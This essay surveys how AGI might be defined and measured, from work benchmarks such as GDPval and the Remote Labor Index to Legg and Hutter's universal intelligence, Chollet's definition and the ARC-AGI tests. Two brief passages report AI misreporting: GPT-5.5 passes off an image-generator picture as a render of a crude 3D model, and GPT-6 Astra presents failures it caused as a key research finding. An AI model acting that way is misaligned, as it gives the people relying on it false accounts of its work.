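Researchers who want to measure economic ability have to answer the questions that the charter leaves open. OpenAI did so in 2025 with the benchmark GDPval. Brand and Burnham (2026) explain how it works in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* OpenAI started from the nine industries that contribute most to US output and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of the work digitally. Experts then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. One task is to prepare a price quotation for a medical equipment buyer, and another is to write a report on an insurance claim. Each task takes a professional about seven hours on average. Other experts compare the AI's work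 with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

GDPval excludes physical work, selects industries by their share of output, and uses the jobs of the mid-2020s. Its results also depend on whether "outperform" includes ties. In February 2026, one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won 50% of its comparisons with professionals and tied another 21%. The model therefore succeeded on 71% of the tasks if matching a professional is enough, but on half, just short of "most", if it has to do better.

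Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of output. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design and quantitative trading. They deliberately leave out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to follow the most advanced models, but it can't show whether AI outperforms people at most work, because it omits so much of that work.

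The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI on freelance jobs that clients paid for. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. The average project took a person 29 hours and cost the client $600. One project was to build a 3D model of a set of earbuds and animate five of its features. Human judges compare the AI's work with what the freelancer delivered. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI's version is at least as good.

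When the index came out, the best AI agent succeeded on 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 38 (15.8%), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the improvement came from better test conditions. The models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised drafts before submission. The budget per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, well below the $600 that clients paid on average.

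The researchers also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge, which gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from the human judges. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how an AI judge might go wrong. GPT-5.5 had to produce a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Its picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to be based on was a crude, untextured shape. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice.

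GDPval scores have risen too. Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers, has tested newer models on the original tasks and on a set of held-out tasks, which test-makers keep back so that developers can't tune their models to them. Two of those models also have results on the Remote Labor Index:

| Test | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval, original tasks | 78.6% | 84.5% |
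| GDPval, Mercor's held-out tasks | 65.3% | 58.9% |
| Remote Labor Index | 15.8% | 8.3% |

Both models do worse on the held-out tasks. This may be because those tasks are harder or because developers have tuned their models to the public ones. The reversal in the models' order slightly favours the second explanation, because harder tasks alone would probably lower both scores without changing which model is ahead. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that old tests become less useful, so an independent repeat of the comparison would be useful.

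The score in the bottom row is lower mostly because the benchmark tests different work. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, which suits language models. The Remote Labor Index favours projects whose results a judge can look at or listen to, such as video, design and architecture, and models are weaker at these. Neither is a random sample of the economy, so GDPval's 78.6% and the Remote Labor Index's 15.8% don't measure how much office or remote work AI can do.

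### From tasks to jobs

Someone who can do each task in a job can't necessarily do the job. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, an AI gets one set of instructions and the necessary files, then hands in its work. An employee has to find out what the client really wants, notice inconsistencies between files, and remember which ideas the boss has already rejected. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even near-perfect scores would mean people in these jobs do more delegating and checking, not that AI had taken over whole professions.

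Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own work. In the first round, announced in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results against the requirements they would expect an employee to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

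The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against taking this to mean that the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements first. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A manager who received that report would have to find the error and rerun the experiment, which might take longer than doing it properly from the start.

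*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a second round with newer models, which Epoch published on 17 November. None of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised "professional outputs that match industry standards". Epoch's result for the same model is a good reason to ask whose standards OpenAI meant. It doesn't refute the claim, because one small research group doesn't represent an industry, and Epoch's researchers may be unusually demanding.

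The test is also biased against the models, because a task can be dropped once AI masters it, much as the town's accounting lost its value once the AI could do it. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping such tasks is reasonable if the aim is to find out what remains for people to do. But if Epoch kept doing this, the models could go on failing every task in the test while they took over more and more of the office's work.

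Another benchmark, ORGWorld, simulates nine-hour workdays in which responsibilities change and the AI has to follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. This comes closer to what "highly autonomous" seems to mean. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. Few employers would keep a person who failed on about 30% of workdays, as Fable 5.2 did.

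### From ability to adoption

Whether employers use a system is a separate question from whether it can do the work. GPT-5.2 had already matched experts on GDPval by early 2026, yet Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* noted that the economic effects were still muted, and took this as a sign that the benchmark was missing something. It probably was, given how neatly packaged the tasks are. But slow adoption is weak evidence of inability, since firms need time to reorganise. In September, *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* (Potts, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis had found less workplace use of AI than the industry's claims would suggest. That finding is useful to anyone worried about next year's jobs, but it doesn't show what the models could do if employers used them.

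Employers can also adopt AI before it does a job as well as people do. A call centre, for example, may replace its staff with a less capable chatbot because it costs a tenth as much.

Robots are an example of how far ability can exceed adoption. They can do 34% of US work by hours, at least in limited settings, but Anthropic finds that they are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%, though a breakthrough in manufacturing could make this happen much sooner. The survey definition of HLMI requires machines to be cheaper as well as better, so today's robots fail to meet it for almost all job tasks. Under the charter, a robot that did a job better than a person but cost ten times as much might still count as outperforming them.

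## Intelligence as performance across all environments

Definitions based on paid work depend on what people pay for in a given year. Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Ben Goertzel, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that didn't depend on this and would apply equally well to a person, a dog, a fly or a chatbot. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they condensed what experts' definitions of human intelligence have in common into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula.

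The formula gives any system a score, without a human comparison group or a threshold for AGI. Its set of tasks is about as large as possible. The weights are supposed to come from mathematics, whereas the makers of Clerk, the imaginary office assistant, had to choose theirs.

### The formula

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an environment repeatedly sends an agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds each time with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps the dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased towards heads, an agent that notices will switch to guessing two. Nobody tells the agent which game it is playing, so it needs to learn as well as play skillfully to score well.

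The formula for an agent's intelligence is:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ (pi) is the agent and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is its intelligence. One environment is written $\mu$ (mu), and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's total reward in that environment, averaged over chance. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity in bits. The large sigma means adding up the product for every environment in $E$.

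$K$ is the Kolmogorov complexity, which for a string of 0s and 1s is the length of the shortest program that prints the string. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because the program would more or less have to contain the whole list. Legg and Hutter number all the environments and define an environment's complexity as the complexity of its number. Roughly, an environment is simple if a short program can simulate it.

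The length of a program also depends on the programming language, so they have to choose one, which they call the reference machine. Formally, it is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program that any other computer can.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment of 2 bits has a weight of 1/4, and one of 10 bits about 1/1,000. The weights can't all be equal, because infinitely many equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter favour simpler environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward people for preferring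 simple patterns.

An environment can be complex without being difficult. For example, it might have very intricate rules but give the agent the maximum reward whatever it does.

Deep Blue scores very low on this measure, because chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and the machine is useless in nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter placed it below a crude program that keeps a table of which action has brought the highest reward after each observation and repeats that action 90% of the time. They also thought a person might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses.

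AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, has the highest possible score by construction. It considers every environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

### How the reference machine can change the ranking

The real sum has infinitely many terms, but two are enough to show how much depends on the choice of reference machine. Suppose the only environments are a coin game and a maze. On one reference machine, the shortest program for the coin game is 2 bits long and the shortest for the maze is 5 bits. (Real programs are much longer.) On another machine, the lengths are swapped.

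| Environment | Weight on the first machine | Weight on the second machine | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 1/4 | 1/32 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Maze | 1/32 | 1/4 | 1.0 | 0 |

On the first machine, A scores 0.4 × 1/4 + 1.0 × 1/32 = 0.131 and B scores 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.150, so B is the more intelligent agent by this measure, even though it can't do the maze at all. On the second machine, the same agents score 0.4 × 1/32 + 1.0 × 1/4 = 0.263 for A and 0.6 × 1/32 = 0.019 for B, so A is far ahead.

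For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters. Any universal machine can imitate any other by first running a translating program, so switching machines changes a string's complexity by at most the length of the translator. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of the programming languages LISP and Python, whose measures of complexity never differ by more than a fixed number of bits. That number is usually negligible when estimating how far a huge file can be compressed.

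It is harder to ignore in Legg and Hutter's formula because complexity is an exponent there. A difference of 3 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 8, as in the example, and a difference of 10 bits by a factor of 1,024. Short programs also receive most of the weight, and even a translator of modest length adds a lot to their length.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a different reference machine could change the relative intelligence of agents. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how serious this problem is and calls the score "entirely subjective". One proof takes the first action of AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent possible, and constructs an environment in which that action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever. A suitable reference machine gives this environment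 99% of the weight and shares the remaining 1% among all the others, so every environment still counts. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. The paper also proves that for any policy a computer can follow, even doing nothing, some reference machine puts it almost at the top of the scale.

### Replies to the objection

These machines are contrived, and one could respond by allowing only simple, sensible ones. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. They may be right, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to find one by looking at how easily universal machines can imitate one another, but the calculation had no solution.

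Another idea is to accept only machines that can imitate some standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short translators. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the standard machine. Requiring short translators also gives less protection than it seems to. One of their contrived machines needs at most 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs, yet it makes AIXI follow a policy chosen by someone else as long as AIXI expects that policy to earn more than 1% of the maximum reward. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers a partial answer: if some class of machines is especially good for learning from data, that class can't allow arbitrary weights.

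*Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that researchers in this branch of mathematics usually avoid the problem by trusting only results that hold on every universal machine. That rule works well for theorems about prediction, but applied to Legg and Hutter's measure, it leaves no rankings. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. So whenever agent A outscores agent B, there is an environment where B does better, and choosing a universal machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight reverses the order.

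Another option is to choose the reference machine deliberately. According to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), Hutter and Peter Sunehag have studied how to build reference machines on which the most useful programs are short. This seems the most workable reply, but somebody has to decide what is useful, and Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid that decision. François Chollet's rival definition, which concerns how efficiently a system learns new skills, has a similar weakness. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) points out that the results of Chollet's definition depend heavily on the programming language, and suggests fixing a language with as little built-in information as possible.

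*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight those environments. This objection would remain even with a perfect reference machine. Preferring simple explanations is a sensible way to learn about an unknown environment, but that doesn't mean doing well in simple environments should count for more. Running a hospital is far more complex than playing noughts and crosses, and most people would consider it much better evidence of intelligence.

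### From the definition to a usable test

Nobody can calculate an agent's score, even with an agreed reference machine. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that prints a string, we would have to run every shorter program and check that none of them prints it. Some of them will still be running after a year, and there is no general method for determining which of those will eventually finish. So we can find a short program, but usually we can't prove that it is the shortest.

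Legg and Hutter replied that they were offering a definition, and that a test only has to approximate it. They compared it with randomness, which mathematicians can define exactly but can test for only by checking a sequence for the patterns they have thought of. A tester could approximate the definition by generating many environments at random, running the agent in each, and weighting the results by the length of each environment's program. Legg and Veness took up this task in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and noted that building a practical test is not straightforward.

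José Hernández-Orallo had already developed a related test, the C-Test, in the late 1990s. It consists of letter sequences like those in IQ tests, except that a formula determines how complex each one is. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12, and the next letter is g, because the sequence alternates between a, z, y, x and a, c, e. The C-Test's measure of complexity counts a program's running time as well as its length, which gets around the problem of programs that never finish. Legg and Hutter's main criticism was that the person or machine taking the test only watches and predicts, whereas in life our actions affect what happens next.

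In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an interactive alternative, the anytime universal intelligence test. An examiner can stop it at any moment and still get an estimate, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. It begins with very simple environments and short time limits. The environments become more complex when the agent does well and simpler when it does badly. Like the C-Test, it includes running time in its measure of complexity. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also excluded environments in which the agent's actions make no difference, and balanced the rewards so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

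Researchers gave a simplified test of performance across environments to a small group of people and a basic learning algorithm called Q-learning, and the two got similar scores. It is much more likely that a few tiny artificial environments miss most of what people are good at than that people are hardly more intelligent than Q-learning. Nobody taking the test could use language or knowledge of the world. The result casts doubt on the simplified test and also suggests that giving most of the weight to simple environments may be a poor way to tell capable agents apart.

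Work on these tests continues. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) presents a C-Test that uses language models as its reference. Other researchers no longer try to cover all environments. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on energy efficiency, calls Legg and Hutter's measure "practically uncomputable" and replaces it with a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks. The sum is easy to calculate, but somebody again has to choose the tasks and weights.

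The formula also doesn't measure how much computing an agent does. An agent that looked up every answer in an impossibly large table would score as well as one that worked the answers out. Legg and Hutter accept this, since they care only about how well an agent performs. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller.

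### The no-free-lunch theorems

A more basic objection is that no system could be good at everything. People usually support this with the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in 1997. Roughly, if every possible problem counts equally, all problem-solving methods do equally well on average.

Suppose a lamp flashes red or green four times, and a program has to predict the fourth flash from the first three. There are 16 possible sequences. Each of the eight possible openings can be followed by red or green, so any prediction is right for one of those two sequences and wrong for the other. Every program therefore gets exactly 8 of the 16 sequences right, whether it predicts that patterns will continue or that they will break.

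The theorems don't rule out a high score on Legg and Hutter's measure, because it gives more weight to sequences with simple patterns, and a program that looks for patterns will do better on those. Our world is also full of regularities, such as day following night, so a method that exploits them can do well here even if it would fail in most imaginable worlds.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, still call the measure "Not Feasible". They argue that a system with finite energy can't be good at infinitely many tasks, because each task's share of the energy would approach zero. But a system doesn't have to divide its energy equally or learn each task from scratch. It can also score highly without being good at everything, since the simplest environments carry most of the weight. In the version of the measure that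 Leike and Hutter analyse, an ordinary computer program can come as close as we like to AIXI's score by storing enough of AIXI's early moves in a table. The table might be absurdly large, so a high score could well be unattainable in practice, but not because of the no-free-lunch theorems.

### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

One of Goldfeder's co-authors, Yann LeCun, won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was for years Meta's best-known AI researcher. He had long disliked the term AGI. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called it a misnomer because "human intelligence is actually quite specialized", and said that Meta preferred "advanced machine intelligence". He went further on a podcast in December 2025, saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that our sense of being general is an illusion, according to The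 Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

His main example was chess, which he said people are bad at because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves. Goldfeder and colleagues develop the point with Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the best player ever, though it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. We call him good at chess because we compare him with other people. In their view, evolution specialised us for surviving in the physical world, and we overlook our weaknesses because we rarely attempt the tasks that would expose them.

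Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it meets. By "general" he meant that a system with the right architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described the human brain and today's large AI models as approximately such systems. On chess, he found it amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

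Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither universal nor general. Even if the brain could in principle compute anything, real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

Performing well across all environments is a very demanding standard. For example, a rule might give a yes-or-no verdict based on 60 yes-or-no facts, which have more than a billion billion combinations. Most of the possible rules have no pattern, and learning such a rule means memorising the verdict for every combination. No person could do that, and no existing computer could do it for more than a negligible share of the rules. By this standard, everything is narrow. But hardly anyone would want to learn a rule without a pattern, so failing the standard tells us little about whether people are general in any sense that matters to them.

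Hassabis's standard has the opposite problem, because even a cheap laptop could compute anything computable with unlimited time and memory, and nobody calls it intelligent for that reason. His better evidence is what people have done with limited brains, such as learning to design aircraft, a skill that played no part in human evolution.

### AGI relative to a set of tasks

A mathematical argument from January 2026 helps to explain how LeCun and Hassabis could talk past each other. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that "this system is an AGI" is an incomplete statement, much like "this town is 40 miles away" without a starting point. To complete it, we have to specify a set of tasks, how often each one comes up (the task distribution), how to score performance, and how much computing, time and data the system may use.

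Majumdar then lists nine conditions that an AGI must meet relative to those choices. Five concern its general competence: it must succeed on most tasks, learn new ones quickly, benefit from earlier experience, combine skills, and cope with small changes. It must also be able to pursue goals on its own, use tools well, judge its chances of success accurately, and respect constraints.

The verdict depends on the distribution, because a system that succeeds at one task and fails at another will pass if the distribution consists only of the first task and fail if it consists only of the second. The same thing happened to Clerk when a critic added laundry and tyres. If a system must pass under every possible distribution, its worst task decides the result, because one of those distributions contains only that task.

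Majumdar's proof doesn't establish his further claim that "arbitrarily small" changes to the task distribution can make a system lose its AGI status. Suppose an AGI may fail on up to 10% of tasks, and a system currently fails on none. Adding a task it can't do would make it fail the test only if that task made up more than 10% of the new mix. A tiny change is enough only for a system already close to the limit.

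Another of his theorems is that no program can always determine correctly, from a system's code, whether that system is an AGI. An examiner who has fixed the task distribution can still estimate a particular system's success rate quite accurately by running it on a few thousand tasks drawn from that distribution.

Majumdar concludes that forecasts of when AGI will arrive have no formal meaning unless they specify the tasks. This is logically correct, and a useful criticism of most forecasts. But the exact tasks matter less while AGI is still far off, just as the exact destination matters less early in a road trip, to use Geoffrey Irving's comparison.

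Legg and Hutter did specify their distribution, by weighting each environment according to its complexity. Changing the reference machine changes that distribution, so the problem with the reference machine is an example of Majumdar's general point. The remaining difference is that only Majumdar limits the system's resources.

### Where the disagreement is real

Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis is about what to call "general". Neither denies that Carlsen would lose to a computer, or that people built the computer. LeCun and his co-authors measure people against all possible problems, within the limits of a real brain. Hassabis asks what the same kind of brain could learn without those limits. Both can be right because, in Majumdar's terms, they have chosen different tasks and different budgets.

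Goldfeder and colleagues propose an alternative, superhuman adaptable intelligence, which is also closer to AGI than its name suggests. It means AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do useful things that humans can't. Once such a system had learned these skills, it would easily meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

LeCun and Hassabis did agree on part of the technical outlook. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that both thought the large language models of the time would not lead to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis thought existing systems were "nowhere near" it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more than seven months later.

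Hassabis disagrees with Goldfeder and colleagues about what researchers should try to build. Goldfeder's group expects specialised systems to outperform general ones, because a system that concentrates on one task can improve more than one that also has to handle unrelated tasks. Hassabis's company is trying to build a single system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The no-free-lunch theorems can't settle this, because real tasks are often related, and what a system learns from one can help with another. So far the evidence from language models favours breadth, since OpenAI did not need a separate model for each of the very different tasks that Astra can do. Specialised systems could still overtake Astra on the tasks that matter most, as chess programs overtook people.

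## Intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, explained in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) why skill at chess means different things in a person and a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. A program may have got its skill in another way. Chollet concluded that skill at a known task, however high, doesn't show intelligence. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills it didn't have before.

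### How developers can buy skill

Chollet complains that developers can make a system more skilled by giving it prior knowledge or training data, without making it more intelligent. Suppose an engineer solves an IQ test question and writes a program that prints the answer. The program gets the question right without any intelligence of its own, because the engineer has already solved it.

A program can also get its skill from data. A very simple program could store millions of situations from a video game, each paired with a good response. In a new situation, it would copy the response from the most similar stored one. With enough examples it would play very well, but those examples wouldn't help it play a different game.

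The AI system OpenAI Five had practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years when it beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions needed only days to find strategies that reliably beat it. The system played a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 were not much better at generalising than the program with the stored situations, though he accepted that later ones might be.

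### The definition step by step

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising.

Someone has to choose the scope, which is the set of tasks under consideration, and decide how much weight to give each task. Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet doesn't try to cover every possible environment. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A very fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, but would die at once on Venus, so fitness is general only relative to the things that human bodies do. For the same reason, he considers AGI an unsound goal if "general" is meant in an absolute sense.

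Priors are what a system already has when it starts on a task. Chollet measures them as a share of the shortest program that solves the task, using the same notion of complexity as Legg and Hutter. Only knowledge relevant to the task counts, so a chess program isn't penalised for also containing French vocabulary.

Experience is the relevant information that the system receives in training and has not yet absorbed. A repeated lesson therefore counts as more experience for a slow learner that still needs it, but not for a quick learner that absorbed it the first time.

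The difficulty of generalising depends on how far the practice differs from the test. In one of Chollet's examples, a program learns that the right answer for −0.75 is "no" and for 0.15 is "yes". The simplest rule that fits is to answer "yes" only for positive numbers. This rule fails when the test number is −0.1, for which the right answer is "yes". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the answer of the nearest one would have got it right. If the simplest rule from practice also works in the test, the difficulty is zero and solving the task is no evidence of intelligence.

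The formula combines these parts:

$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{D}{P + E}\right]$$

For each task $T$ in the scope, $\omega_T$ (omega) is the value of the task and $\theta_T$ (theta) is the level of skill that counts as solving it. $D$ is the difficulty of generalising, $P$ is priors and $E$ is experience. $C$ is one possible course of training and $p_C$ is its probability. The sum includes only courses that bring the system up to the required skill, so a system that reaches it half the time gets less credit than one that always does.

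Suppose three programs play an unfamiliar card game, and all three end up winning 80% of their matches. Quick learns from 10 practice games, each containing 4% of the information needed for a good strategy. Slow plays 100 games that repeat the same ten lessons, because it must see each lesson ten times before learning anything from it. Ready doesn't practise, because its programmer built in 90% of the strategy. The task has a value of 1, and each program always reaches the required skill.

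| Program | Priors | Experience | Difficulty | Final skill | Intelligence on this task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Slow | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Ready | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.09 |

A benchmark that records only the final skill would score them equally. By Chollet's formula, Quick is about eight times as intelligent as Slow and nine times as intelligent as Ready. Ready scores low both because its priors are large and because they leave it little to work out for itself.

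Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, since they too depend on finding the shortest possible programs. Chollet instead advises comparing only systems that can learn the same tasks, to the same level, from similar priors, and then seeing which needs less experience. For comparisons with people, he suggests tests that require only core knowledge, the psychologists' term for what humans seem to be born with: some grasp of objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

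One of the speakers in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence. That doubt seems right, because an old judge may learn new things slowly and still decide difficult cases excellently, and most people would call her intelligent for those decisions. Chollet says he is offering a definition that is useful for research, not the one true definition. It is useful mainly where a system will face tasks its makers didn't foresee.

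### Wang's alternative

Pei Wang also puts learning at the centre. He defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. For example, a nurse on a night ward may have to treat a new patient with an incomplete medical history while two other patients are calling for her. She lacks the facts and the time to work out the best possible response, so she relies on what has worked before and changes her mind when she learns something new.

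Wang treats this shortage as part of what intelligence is. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it falls outside Wang's definition. Chollet's formula is in between, because it penalizes a system for using information but not for taking time, so a program that plays one practice game and then computes for a year keeps its full score. Chollet mentions that the formula could also penalize the use of time, computing or energy.

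The weakness of Wang's definition is that it identifies a kind of system without specifying how well the system must perform, so nobody could use it to check Brockman's or Huang's announcement. A rat and a bad student both meet it, because both adapt with too little knowledge and time. Wang describes his own reasoning system, NARS, as roughly the kind of AGI that can *try* to solve any problem one can represent to it, and he acknowledges that critics find this reading vague.

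### From grid puzzles to unfamiliar games

Chollet turned his definition into a test in the same 2019 paper. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of 1,000 puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of "before" and "after" grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule and draw the "after" for a new grid. In one puzzle, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. Every puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 puzzles private so that developers couldn't program in their answers or train on them.

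People find such puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. AI systems did badly for years. ARC Prize (2024), the organisation that runs the tests, reported that the best score in a public competition rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. That December, OpenAI's model o3 scored 75.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

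ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format with harder rules. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle. The winning competition score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026, when Yi-Chia Chen won the contest's Grand Prize (EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026)).

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. At each step, a system receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). It gets no instructions, so it has to try things, notice what changes, guess what counts as winning and then plan.

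The scoring is closer to Chollet's definition than a pass rate would be, because it counts actions, which measure experience. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, then calculated the median number of actions for each level among those who completed it. A system scores 100% if it completes every level in no more than the median number of actions. This is a higher standard than the average person reaches, because people who gave up on a level don't affect its median. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

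The best AI score was about 0.5% at launch. GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. GPT-6 Astra followed in September.

### What the gap in Astra's scores means

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% with two different harnesses, the software used to run the test. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the "provider adapter", also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations so that they stay within the model's length limit.

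The two figures also come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. The fair comparisons are within a row:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had explained the problem in July, after looking at how GPT-5.6 Sol played. The official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. That would explain why effort matters so much in the standard column and so little in the other. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the gap is second largest with effort set to "none", when there should be hardly any hidden reasoning to keep. The summaries probably matter too.

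*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) is half right. The harness makes a difference of at least 36 points, but the same two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games only from 13.3% to 38.3%. The public games were, if anything, easier for Sol than the ones ARC Prize used for the official scores, where it got 7.8%. So most of the gap between Sol's 38% and Astra's 99% must come from the model. The adapter also contains no knowledge of the games and returns to Astra only its own earlier reasoning.

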